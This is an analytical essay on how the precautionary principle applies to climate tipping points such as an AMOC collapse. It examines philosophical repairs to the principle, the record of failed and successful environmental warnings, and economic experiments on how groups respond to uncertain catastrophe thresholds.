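Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* keeps Manson's three parts and adds a requirement of consistency. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. People must therefore judge the remedy by the same standards of harm and knowledge as the danger.

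Requiring a well-understood mechanism whose conditions are accumulating addresses Manson's objection. If a catastrophe only has to be conceivable, people should cut emissions because the AMOC could collapse, but they should also not cut them because the cuts could cause a war. That standard is inconsistent, so they need a stricter one. An AMOC collapse still qualifies when the mechanism must be well understood and its conditions accumulating. A world war set off by gradual cuts doesn't, because nobody has described the steps well enough to say which conditions would lead to it. Cutting emissions is therefore justified under the stricter standard.

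Steel also required efficiency, which means minimising a precaution's harmful side effects. Under his meta-precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty should not paralyse decisions about serious threats. Without this principle, people could satisfy consistency by raising the standard of knowledge until nothing met it, and then fail to act.

Requiring consistency also answers Sunstein's charge, as long as at least one remedy meets the requirement. If every speed of emissions cuts is either too slow to protect the AMOC or too fast to be safe, no consistent precaution exists. Whether any speed avoids both problems depends on the state of energy technology, which the principle can't settle.

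The precautionary principle is also hard to combine with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, as Stefánsson (2018) showed in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* by proving impossibility results for two plausible formulations. Suppose people accept one extra chance in ten million of catastrophe in return for a large ordinary benefit, such as a power station for a poor region. If they do this a million times, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 10%. A principle that allows the first power station seems to allow the rest, but forbidding the first would mean forbidding most of what people do. Hansen's Iowa coal plant raises the same problem.

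Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* objects to one of his assumptions, which is roughly that some reduction in the chance of disaster always exactly makes up for a given loss of ordinary goods. People who think the two have no common measure would reject it. Rejecting it blocks Peterson's proof, but leaves a government with no guidance on how many power stations to allow.

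### What people owe to those who come later

Catriona McKinnon's 2009 case for precaution, which rests on justice, is also based on Rawls's theory. She gave two arguments and thought the better one was about "unbearable strains". Rawls held that people should not agree to principles they couldn't bring themselves to honour once they had to live with the results. People born after a climate catastrophe could hardly accept a rule that had let earlier generations risk it for the sake of cheaper energy. McKinnon argued that strong uncertainty about such catastrophes strengthens the case for preventing them, given how bad they would be.

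She welcomed the fact that people who prefer ordinary risk assessment often reach the same policy for different reasons, by estimating probabilities.

But someone living now could make the same complaint. A family struggling with expensive energy might say it cannot accept a rule that keeps it poor for the sake of people not yet born. McKinnon's principle requires people to protect others "adequately", and she saw that it is hard to say what is adequate when the chance of catastrophe could be almost anything between 0 and 100%. Shue proposed judging this by whether the mechanism is known and the conditions for it are accumulating. These criteria help to show which catastrophes later generations could reasonably complain about. How much the poor should pay to prevent them is a separate question of justice, and the strains argument leaves it open unless the burden falls on people who can bear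 it.

### Possibilities that nobody has ruled out

Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science, examined the phrase "cannot be ruled out." Scientists can call an outcome possible without having a probability for it, but they need a standard for doing so. Under what Betz called modal inductivism, an outcome counts as possible only after someone has shown that it is consistent with what scientists know. Under modal falsificationism, it counts as possible until someone has shown that it conflicts with what they know.

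Inductivism can miss a real danger that nobody has modelled yet. Falsificationism admits a danger as soon as someone thinks of it, so the list of worst cases has no end. Betz avoided choosing between them by recognising several kinds of possibility. Scientists can distinguish outcomes they have shown to be consistent with their knowledge from outcomes that someone has merely described, and treat refuted outcomes as impossible.

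Under this scheme, the claim that "a threshold near 1.6 °C cannot be ruled out" could belong to either of the surviving groups. It needs support beyond its wording to leave the merely described group, and climate models in which the AMOC collapses at modest warming provide some, to the extent that people trust the models.

Eugen Pissarskoi, another defender of precaution, put less distance between the groups. He considered a limit of 560 parts per million for greenhouse gases, counted as carbon dioxide, which people often link to the 2 °C goal. That amount would warm the planet by 11 °C in one high-sensitivity climate model, but at the other extreme it might cause only 1 °C of warming. He concluded that only the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million was sure to be safe. But returning to that level would mean removing so much carbon dioxide from the air that the effort would compete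 with food production for land and water, perhaps leading to conflict and even nuclear war.

So he found a possible catastrophe on both sides, much as Manson had predicted. He proposed choosing the danger that people could still influence after it began, which he thought was true of a social crisis but not of a runaway climate. Steigleder and colleagues reply that people may find it easier to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight than to calm a spreading war. They also object that one extreme model run does not verify that an outcome is possible. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report later supported them, finding that doubling carbon dioxide from 280 to 560 parts per million would very likely cause 2 to 5 °C of warming.

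### How strong the evidence has to be

Hopster combines several of these repairs. He first requires a danger to meet a minimum standard of evidence. He then applies a rule he calls inverse linkage, under which people need less evidence the worse the danger is. Without the minimum, a large enough imagined harm would make up for having no evidence, as it did for the mugger. His example is the fear that 5G networks will ruin people's health. The supposed harm is enormous, but there seems to be no credible scientific basis for it, so inverse linkage doesn't apply.

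He doesn't give a number for the minimum, but he lists factors that bear on it: whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, how far experts agree, whether the system tends to produce surprises, and whether something similar has happened before.

Peterson and J. Adam Carter found a puzzle in any such minimum probability. Suppose a model gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will begin to collapse by 2050, and people have only 50% confidence in the model. Multiplying the two gives 9%. The less people trust the model, the lower the result, so doubt about the science makes precaution harder to justify, which Carter and Peterson thought was backwards.

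Hopster answers that multiplying is correct as long as people focus on one outcome, the worst realistic one. Weaker evidence for that outcome means less reason to guard against it. Doubt calls for more caution only when it widens the range of outcomes, and people should allow for that when they choose the worst case.

His 9% is correct only if there is no chance of collapse when the model is wrong. If the chance in that case is 30%, the total is half of 18% plus half of 30%, or 24%, which is higher than the model's own figure. Distrust of a model can therefore raise or lower the probability of collapse. Anyone who argues that the danger is smaller because the models are unreliable has to explain what they expect if the models are wrong.

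The philosopher John Broome thinks that even without firm numbers, people should make their best estimate of the probability and use the economists' method. Hopster replies that for some dangers the estimate will be either too vague to produce a recommendation or more precise than the evidence supports. Their disagreement is limited, because Hopster accepts that people can always put the evidence for a real possibility into some range of probabilities. He thinks they should then act on the top of the range. If they are told that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.001% and 10%, they should plan for 10%.

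That advice makes a large practical difference. For example, the AMOC's threshold has a 5 to 50% chance of lying below 2 °C. An emissions cut that prevents a crossing is worthwhile only if the loss avoided is more than 20 times the cost of the cut at 5%, but only twice the cost at 50%. Critics can fairly question using the top of the range, since that choice has to rest on a judgement that missing a catastrophe is worse than overspending.

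### Three claims

The rules are easier to compare when applied to three claims. The first is that warming will cause the AMOC to collapse. The second, invented for this comparison, is that some unknown process will make the Earth uninhabitable once carbon dioxide reaches 450 parts per million. The third is that rapid emissions cuts would cause a catastrophe.

| Test | AMOC collapse | Unknown process at 450 | Catastrophe from rapid cuts |
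|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic and unacceptable outcome | Yes | Not realistic | Yes for a sudden end to fossil fuels, doubtful for gradual cuts |
| Known mechanism, conditions accumulating | Yes | No mechanism | Mechanism known, conditions depend on policy |
| Prevention not too costly | Disputed | Unknown | Yes, by slowing the cuts or protecting food and power |
| Precaution passes its own standard | Yes, if the cuts are safe | No | Yes, if slower cuts still protect the climate |
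| More than merely described | Yes, in models | No | Yes, at least for lost fertiliser |

The invented claim fails every test that anyone can apply to it. Like the threshold argument, it has a rising quantity, a threshold and a terrible outcome, and no experiment has ruled it out. But it doesn't explain how the carbon dioxide would do the damage. Without an explanation, nobody can say which conditions are accumulating, and someone else can claim with equal support that an unknown process will make the Earth uninhabitable unless carbon dioxide reaches 450 parts per million. There is also some evidence against the invented claim, since carbon dioxide was well above that level before Antarctica froze, and life flourished.

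The claim that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) could collapse has good support, because salt feedback explains a collapse, past climates contain changes that look like one, and several models reproduce it. A more exact claim, such as "the AMOC will collapse if warming passes 1.6 °C", has less support, because it relies on the same mechanism but there is hardly any evidence for the number.

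Whether precaution permits rapid cuts depends on how rapid they are. If governments stopped all use of natural gas next year, fertiliser production would fall and many people would go hungry. The steps are as well understood as those of an AMOC collapse, so anyone who takes precaution seriously must count this danger too. By Steel's standard, it rules out a sudden halt as a precaution against the collapse, but it doesn't rule out replacing fossil fuels as fast as substitutes become available.

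People also have more control over the conditions for a famine caused by climate policy, which build up only if governments keep cutting emissions while harvests fail. Governments can stop the cuts, but they can't restart an ocean circulation that has shut down. This favours risking a transition that is somewhat too fast over one that is somewhat too slow, though less strongly than Pissarskoi thought, since reversing a policy doesn't bring back people who have already starved.

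### Where the razor and the rules part

A critic who relies on Hitchens's razor should accept much of this. The repaired rules give no support to a danger that someone has merely described, so they dismiss the unknown process at 450, as the razor does. They also dismiss the threshold argument when the only support for a nearby threshold is that "it cannot be ruled out".

Under Gardiner's and Shue's rules, knowledge of a mechanism and of past collapses is evidence of a danger, even when nobody can convert it into a probability, so the danger counts in decisions. A critic might instead say that there is no evidence for an AMOC collapse because nobody can give its probability.

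Steigleder and colleagues point out, against both sides, that not knowing the exact warming that triggers an event is different from having no idea how likely it is. Someone who understands the conditions can often say that an event is improbable below a certain warming. Whether to run a small risk then depends on what people would gain by it and how quickly the harm would come. They think that if the East Antarctic ice sheet took several centuries to melt, people might have time to adapt, especially if they had grown richer meanwhile. The rules for missing probabilities don't suit such a case, because some rough probabilities are available.

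When probabilities really are missing, the response should depend partly on why. Hopster suggests that if scientists have only preliminary findings, people might spend mostly on research. If the uncertainty comes from the system itself, more research is unlikely to reduce it soon, and the money is better spent on reducing the danger. Both are partly true of the AMOC. Better models could show whether the circulation would survive slow warming, but research can't remove the uncertainty that comes from chance.

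## How past warnings turned out

A critic may reject the threshold argument, without considering any rule for uncertain dangers, on the grounds that earlier warnings of climate catastrophe came to nothing. President Trump made this argument to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. According to Axios' *Greatest con job* (2025), he said that all the predictions by the UN and many others "were wrong" and that stupid people had made them. He also claimed that scientists had switched to the term "climate change" because "that way they can't miss", a remark FactCheck.org examined in *Trump Misleads on Climate Change and Renewables at U.N*. The two complaints are inconsistent, because predictions that were all wrong must have been able to miss.

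### Forty-eight expired forecasts

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, that gave a date for climate catastrophe. By the end of 2020, 48 of those dates (61%) had passed without the catastrophe, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a release from Carnegie Mellon, the researchers' university. About 43% of the 79 forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Some forecasters were wrong repeatedly. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted environmental collapse since 1970, at times with what he called "near certainty", and Prince Charles, now King Charles III, gave a new date when an old one expired.

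The 11 forecasts from before 2000 dated the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 later ones dated it 21 years ahead. Rode and Fischbeck concluded that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away, but that is true only of the average. At least 37 of the later forecasts had expired by 2020, and each of those must have dated the catastrophe less than 20 years ahead. Most of the later forecasts were therefore shorter than the average, and a minority with distant dates pulled it up.

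Fischbeck compared the record to the boy who cried wolf, because someone who has watched many forecasts fail may ignore the next one. He thought much of climate science was solid. The weak step, in his view, was usually predicting that a physical change, such as sea level rise, would lead to a social catastrophe, because people adapt. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that left it out had more search results, so the failures people remember come disproportionately from the most confident and least qualified forecasters.

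The record is also skewed as evidence because, as Rode pointed out, truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". If someone predicts that humanity will die out by 2010, anyone able to check in 2020 will find that the forecast was wrong, whether the risk was tiny or large. This does not excuse failed forecasts of lesser disasters, such as drowned islands, because people would have been around to see those disasters.

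### Dates for events and dates for action

Whether a forecast has expired depends on what its date meant. A forecaster may mean that something will happen by 2000, or that people must act by 2000 to prevent something later. If nothing happens by 2000, the first forecast was wrong, but the second could still be right because the predicted event would come later.

In 1982 Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, warned of devastation within 20 years "as complete, as irreversible as any nuclear holocaust". It didn't happen, and people can't be credited with averting it, because carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a third between 1982 and 2000. In 1990 he gave a deadline for action instead, saying that the world would win or lose the climate struggle in the first years of that decade. AgWeb's *Doomsday Addiction*, an opinion piece about fifty years of failed predictions,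 treats the second warning as a repeat of the first.

The most quoted case is the Associated Press story *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked* (1989), based on an interview with Noel Brown, director of the U.N. Environment Programme's New York office. Brown said that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if people did not reverse the warming trend by 2000, and that governments had ten years to solve the problem before it went beyond human control. People now cite this as a prediction that the Maldives would be under water by 2000.

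Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) traced Brown's figures to papers for a conference on sea-level rise held later in the year of his warning. The papers estimated that a one-metre rise could inundate 15% of Bangladesh and that a two-metre rise could cover over half of the populated islands of the Maldives. Their scenarios ran to 2100, and none of them gave a ten-year deadline. The deadline seems to have come from Brown himself, who was not a climate scientist.

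Brown claimed that the problem would be beyond human control after ten years. The lack of disaster in 2000 didn't disprove this, but later research did. It found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each ton not emitted lowers the peak, whether in 2000 or 2040. Brown was closer to the truth about sea level, because oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly that past emissions will keep the seas rising for centuries.

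A UN report from the spring of 1989 warned that within 60 years rising oceans could inundate land where a billion people lived at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World : ‘Greenhouse’ Peril Stressed*. The forecast runs to 2049 but already looks much too high, since the seas have risen by little more than a tenth of a metre so far.

After Arctic summer ice shrank to a record low in 2007, the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, told the BBC that his projection of ice-free summers by 2013 might be too conservative. In December 2009 Al Gore told a meeting in Copenhagen that, according to some of Maslowski's models, there was a 75% chance of an ice-free Arctic during some summer months within five to seven years. Maslowski replied that he didn't know how Gore had arrived at the figure. In a 2012 paper, Maslowski and his colleagues projected an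 ice-free date of 2016, give or take three years, by extending the recent loss of ice volume in a straight line to zero. Scientists call the Arctic practically ice-free when ice covers less than 1 million square kilometres. At its smallest in September 2019, the ice still covered more than 4 million.

The 2012 projection was wrong. Gore's forecast is harder to judge, because a 75% chance allows for a miss one time in four. The error came from extending a short trend in a straight line to zero, and the Ditlevsens also used a straight line to date the collapse of the AMOC. Critics are right to distrust this method, but Arctic summer sea ice has still shrunk a great deal since the 1980s, and the IPCC expects at least one practically ice-free September before 2050. Most scientists stopped calling summer sea ice a tipping element because it declines in step with warming, not because of the missed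 dates.

### How a target became a deadline

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Newspapers took the early end of that range and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, reconstructed how a vague aim had turned into a date:

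1. In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without giving a number.
2. From the mid-1990s they increasingly took 2 °C of warming as the limit, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5 °C.
3. Once scientists had found that peak warming follows total emissions, they could convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people may still emit.
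4. Dividing the budget by the yearly emissions gives a number of years, which universities and institutes now display on countdown clocks.

Each conversion is reasonable, but the result is easy to misread. If the budget is 400 billion tons and people emit 40 billion tons a year, the budget lasts ten years. If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero over twenty years, the total stays within the same budget. The clock shows how fast people are using up an allowance they set themselves, and no physical event has to happen when it reaches zero.

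A climate target is a decision about how much risk to accept. Like a speed limit, it can rest on good evidence without marking a point where danger suddenly begins. A tipping threshold is a physical property of an ice sheet or ocean current, and governments cannot change it by agreement. People confuse the two especially easily at 1.5 °C, because the 2022 review of tipping elements gave that figure as its central estimate for several of them. But governments had adopted the target seven years earlier, and the review put a wide range around each estimate. Passing 1.5 °C therefore means missing the target, but does not by itself show that a threshold has been crossed.

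Asayama and colleagues feared that deadlines would backfire. If a deadline passes without disaster, people may conclude the science was wrong. Politicians may also find it easier to extend a deadline than to meet it. They could let warming exceed the limit for a while, or reflect sunlight to hold the temperature down, though only as a temporary measure until someone removed the carbon dioxide. The five researchers urged the IPCC to challenge the 12-year claim publicly. They also expected the effects of climate change to be "intermittent, slow and gradual", which is fair for most effects but assumes that the climate will not tip.

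Some deadlines for action hold up, however. *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, 2020) recalls a 2017 article in *Nature* in which prominent climate figures warned that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not start to fall by 2020. Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then rose to new highs, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. The warning, which named its goal and used arithmetic that anyone could check, looks about right for the stricter Paris goal of 1.5 °C.

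In March 2009 Prince Charles said in Rio de Janeiro that the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. That deadline passed in 2017, and in 2019 he described the next 18 months as decisive. Someone who sets a second deadline ought to explain whether the first was wrong, or whether it was right and less can now be saved.

### Warnings that were right or too weak

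In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency report, counts this as the first signal for action on CFCs. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but estimates of the danger then fell. In 1979 the US National Research Council estimated that 16.5% of the ozone would eventually be lost. In 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4%.

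In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had forecast the ozone hole, because the models covered only reactions between gases. Over Antarctica, the decisive reactions take place on the surfaces of clouds that form only in extreme cold. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the hole to chlorine.

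The ozone hole is close to what people who make the threshold argument fear. A pollutant whose effects had seemed small and distant caused a large and sudden one, at a time when official estimates of future ozone loss were falling. This should worry critics who treat the absence of a collapse in models as a sign of safety. But Molina and Rowland based their warning on a mechanism and a gas that was measurably building up in the air, which is the evidence that Shue's test requires. They never argued that a hole might be near because nobody could rule it out. When governments acted on the known danger, they also limited the hole, which nobody had foreseen.

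Official climate forecasts have a better record than the famous failures suggest. Inside Climate News' *Trump Takes His ‘Green Energy Scam’ Talk to the UN* cited two studies in response to the president. One found that the IPCC's middle projection from 1995 underestimated sea-level rise over the next 30 years by less than a centimetre. The other compared observed warming with 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. These successes all concern gradual change, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone could forecast a tipping event.

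Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue in *Climate endgame* that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" and that the worst outcomes therefore get too little study. The IPCC may well err in this way, but Ehrlich plainly did not, so whether warnings are generally too strong or too weak depends on whose warnings one counts.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have compiled lists of dangers that governments supposedly regulated for nothing, including ozone depletion and global warming. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons from early warnings* report, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 such cases, most of them from four of these lists. (Steffen Foss Hansen is a different person from the climate scientist James Hansen.) They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had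 acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95%), that the risk did not exist. For evidence, they used international reviews where there were any, then national reviews, and otherwise the research literature.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
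| One risk traded against another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four were a US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that came back but did little damage.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but their figures don't quite establish this. Setting aside the unregulated cases, the trade-offs and the partly examined risks leaves 64 cases. Four of them, or 6%, are false alarms, but the share would be 56% if all 32 undecided cases proved harmless. The definition also leaves out false alarms that never led to regulation. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism had no sound evidence behind it, and vaccination rates in Britain fell, yet it is among the 11 unregulated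 cases because no government restricted the vaccine. The researchers acknowledged that others might sort the cases somewhat differently. Their finding is a strong answer to the critics' lists, since even people looking for false alarms had found few clear ones, but it doesn't measure how often warnings fail.

The swine flu case is the most instructive, because the officials reasoned much as people do about climate tipping points. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions, and three theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due. President Ford's advisers thought there was little to lose, and he decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic did not occur, but after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, doctors noticed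 more cases than usual of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the campaign stopped.

Hansen and Tickner did not think the decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew at the time. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed this. Sceptics of rapid emissions cuts can fairly cite the case when they ask what effects a precaution will have and whether a cheaper first step would keep the same choice open. Storing the vaccine might have done that for the flu, but waiting to cut emissions adds carbon dioxide that stays in the air for centuries.

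### The Chicken Little argument

In the blog post *Earth Day, Doomsday, and Chicken Little*, Aaronson describes a critic who recalls the 1970s panics about overpopulation, oil and global cooling, says the doomsayers were wrong each time, and asks why this time should be any different. Aaronson names this argument after Chicken Little, the character in a children's story who thinks the sky is falling.

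Aaronson first answered that the alarmists were sometimes right, citing warnings about Hitler and the ozone layer. A reader, Jonathan Shewchuk, added the occasions when nuclear war nearly broke out. Aaronson replied that forgetting these was like surviving a heart attack thanks to the world's best cardiologists, then deciding you can eat all the fried bacon you want. These examples refute the claim that alarms always fail, which is all they need to do, but they don't rule out that alarms usually fail.

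In his second answer, Aaronson imagined a planet whose population doubles every generation until it uses up its resources and dies out. Every generation has doomsayers, and all but the last generation's are wrong. But because of the doubling, the last generation contains about half of everyone who ever lived there, and the last seven contain more than 99%. A person picked at random is therefore very likely to live near the end. This is a version of the Doomsday Argument, and it assumes that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. Another assumption, which gives more weight to histories with more people in them, cancels the effect exactly. Aaronson thought that no science could settle which assumption is right. He argued that the Chicken Little argument rests on similar guesses about which generation one is likely to belong to, so the two arguments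 cancel out and both sides have to rely on the evidence.

That argument works against someone who finds it implausible that the crisis would come in our own lifetime, but not against the simpler complaint that people who keep raising false alarms are unreliable. Someone can distrust Ehrlich without having any theory about their own place in history.

The plainer complaint supports less than its users think, though. Suppose, as before, that the probability of a nearby threshold is 0.30, and that a campaigner announces a catastrophe every year whatever the evidence. The announcement is equally likely whether the threshold is near or far away, so after hearing it the probability is still 0.30. People are right to ignore the campaigner, but they have learned nothing about whether the AMOC is near a threshold.

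A critic who infers a low probability of danger from failed alarms has to assume that the new warning is of the same kind. A common rule estimates the chance that the next forecast is right by adding one to the number of past successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. After 48 failures in 48 forecasts, that chance is 1 in 50. At that probability, a precaution is still worth taking if the loss it prevents is more than 50 times its cost. The 48 forecasts were also not independent, since some were the same person repeating the same claim.

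The main dispute is whether the warning about climate thresholds resembles the warnings that failed. Most of the listed failures were confident predictions of a social catastrophe by a given date. The claim that the AMOC may have a threshold has no date, concerns a physical change, and comes from specialists who give a range several degrees wide. Without a date, the claim can never be listed as a failure, which is a weakness by Popper's standard and not evidence that it is accurate. The ozone warning seems a closer match because its chemistry was known and its scale was poorly known, but using it as the model means selecting a warning that proved correct.

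Global cooling shows how memory distorts such comparisons. Scientists never had a consensus on cooling like the present one on warming, as FactCheck.org noted in its reply to Trump, but people remember the magazine covers about an ice age. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck reviewed the papers published between 1965 and 1979 and found 7 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming.

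Both sides tend to choose past cases by their outcomes. Statisticians at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only when a disaster has struck, predicting disaster every time "becomes a worthwhile strategy", as Sebastian Lerch, one of the statisticians, explained in a release on the German science news service idw. The reverse is also true. If 10 of 100 suspected dangers turn out to be real, judging forecasts only by the other 90 rewards predicting safety every time.

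| Cases used to judge | Someone who always warns | Someone who never warns |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 real dangers | Right 10 times | Right 0 times |
| The 90 harmless ones | Right 0 times | Right 90 times |

Someone who knows nothing about the dangers can have a perfect record by always warning, if only real dangers are counted, or by never warning, if only false alarms are. The case studies in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* were all real dangers that people had ignored, such as asbestos, while the AgWeb piece draws on false alarms. A fair test needs both kinds of case, including dangers that nobody warned about and quiet years in which nobody expected anything, and no one has assembled such a list for climate.

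Some warnings can't be judged right or wrong, because people acted on them. Before 2000, programmers spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked. Others pointed out that countries which had done much less also had few failures. Scientists have no second Earth where people ignored the climate warnings, so they can't make a similar comparison. If emissions fall and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation keeps flowing, its survival won't show whether the cuts saved it or it was never in danger.

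## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to an unknown threshold

An unknown threshold could be a good reason to cut emissions and still not persuade people to do so. Researchers have tested how people respond mainly with games played for money, in which a group loses heavily unless its members together pay enough to prevent the loss. They have also asked the public about tipping points in a few surveys. In the best-known games, groups that didn't know the threshold had a reason to pay more than groups that did, but they paid about half as much.

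### A game with a shared loss

The German biologist Manfred Milinski and four colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and nobody got their contributions back. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability they knew from the start.

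A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the others did the same. When missing the target carried a 90% risk of losing the remaining money, a player who paid nothing in a failing group would keep only €4 on average, yet just half of the ten groups reached the target. At a 50% risk, one group in ten reached it. At 10% none did, which is unsurprising because a player who paid nothing would then keep €36 on average.

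Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, made the target itself uncertain. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a different game in groups of ten, under these rules:

- Each player could give up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each.
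- Every chip that anyone gave paid each of the ten players €0.05.
- If the group gave fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

The cheap chips stand for ordinary emissions cuts, the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and the €0.05 for the benefit of slowing gradual warming. The instructions never mentioned the climate, so that players' opinions about it would not affect their choices. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an amount, and everyone saw both figures. Pledges were not binding.

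### Why a blurred threshold invites free riding

If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, the players can make the group safe by giving 15 each, at a cost of €6 per player. A player who kept the last expensive chip would save €1 and give up €0.05, but the total would fall to 149 and the player would also lose €15. Nobody gains by holding back, so the agreement needs no policing. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

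It is also stable for everyone to give nothing, because no single player can supply 150 chips. Someone who expects the others to give nothing should therefore do the same. To reach 150, the players have to believe that the others will contribute, and talking beforehand helps them believe this.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200. Each chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who gives it and €2 to the group, so the group does best by giving all 200 chips. Each player would end up with €10, compared with a loss of €4 if nobody gave anything.

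But if all ten agreed to give everything, a player who kept the ten expensive chips would save €10. That player would lose €0.50 in benefits and face an extra 10% risk of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50. The player would be €8 better off. Economists call this free riding. If everyone reasons this way, the agreement collapses and they are all worse off, which is known as a prisoners' dilemma.

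When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, each chip reduces the expected loss by the same small amount, as if the damage were gradual, and no one's contribution is the one that saves the group.

The slope gets steeper as the range narrows. If the range is w chips wide, an expensive chip returns 15/w + 0.05 euros to the player who gives it. That exceeds its €1 cost when w is less than about 15.8. The general formula for this dividing line is

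φ = X / (c − b)

where X is each player's loss from crossing the threshold, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is the benefit that each chip brings to every player. When the range is narrower than φ, the players only have to coordinate. When it is wider, they face a prisoners' dilemma.

### What the groups did

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with threshold ranges on both sides of the line. Every range was centred on 150, and ten groups played each version.

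| Threshold | Return to the giver on a €1 chip | Groups certain to be safe | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply where the formula predicted. When the threshold range was 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had some chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, all ten groups gave fewer than 140 chips, so they were certain to suffer the loss.

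With only ten groups per version, a result of no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%. But average contributions also fell sharply between the second and third rows, and a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect in the 2012 game. Barrett and Dannenberg ran a version with a known threshold of 150 in which the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups cooperated to avoid it. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, no group contributed enough to be sure of avoiding the loss. Three groups lowered their chance of the loss, to 91%, 86% and 80%, but all three missed the thresholds that a computerised spinning wheel then chose.

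Players who faced an unknown threshold between 100 and 200 proposed more chips on average than those who knew the threshold (166 compared with 152), but gave only 77. Many could see that 200 was best for the group. Some later said in a questionnaire that they proposed less because they thought the others would find a lower figure more credible. Most players described themselves as risk-averse, but this made no detectable difference to what they gave.

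A purely selfish player in this version would give nothing, so the 77 chips are also evidence that an unknown threshold has some effect on how much people give. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) checked this by adding a version with no threshold, in which chips brought only the small gradual benefit. Those groups gave 49 chips on average. The unknown threshold therefore raised contributions by more than half, although the extra chips added almost no safety, because protection began only at 100.

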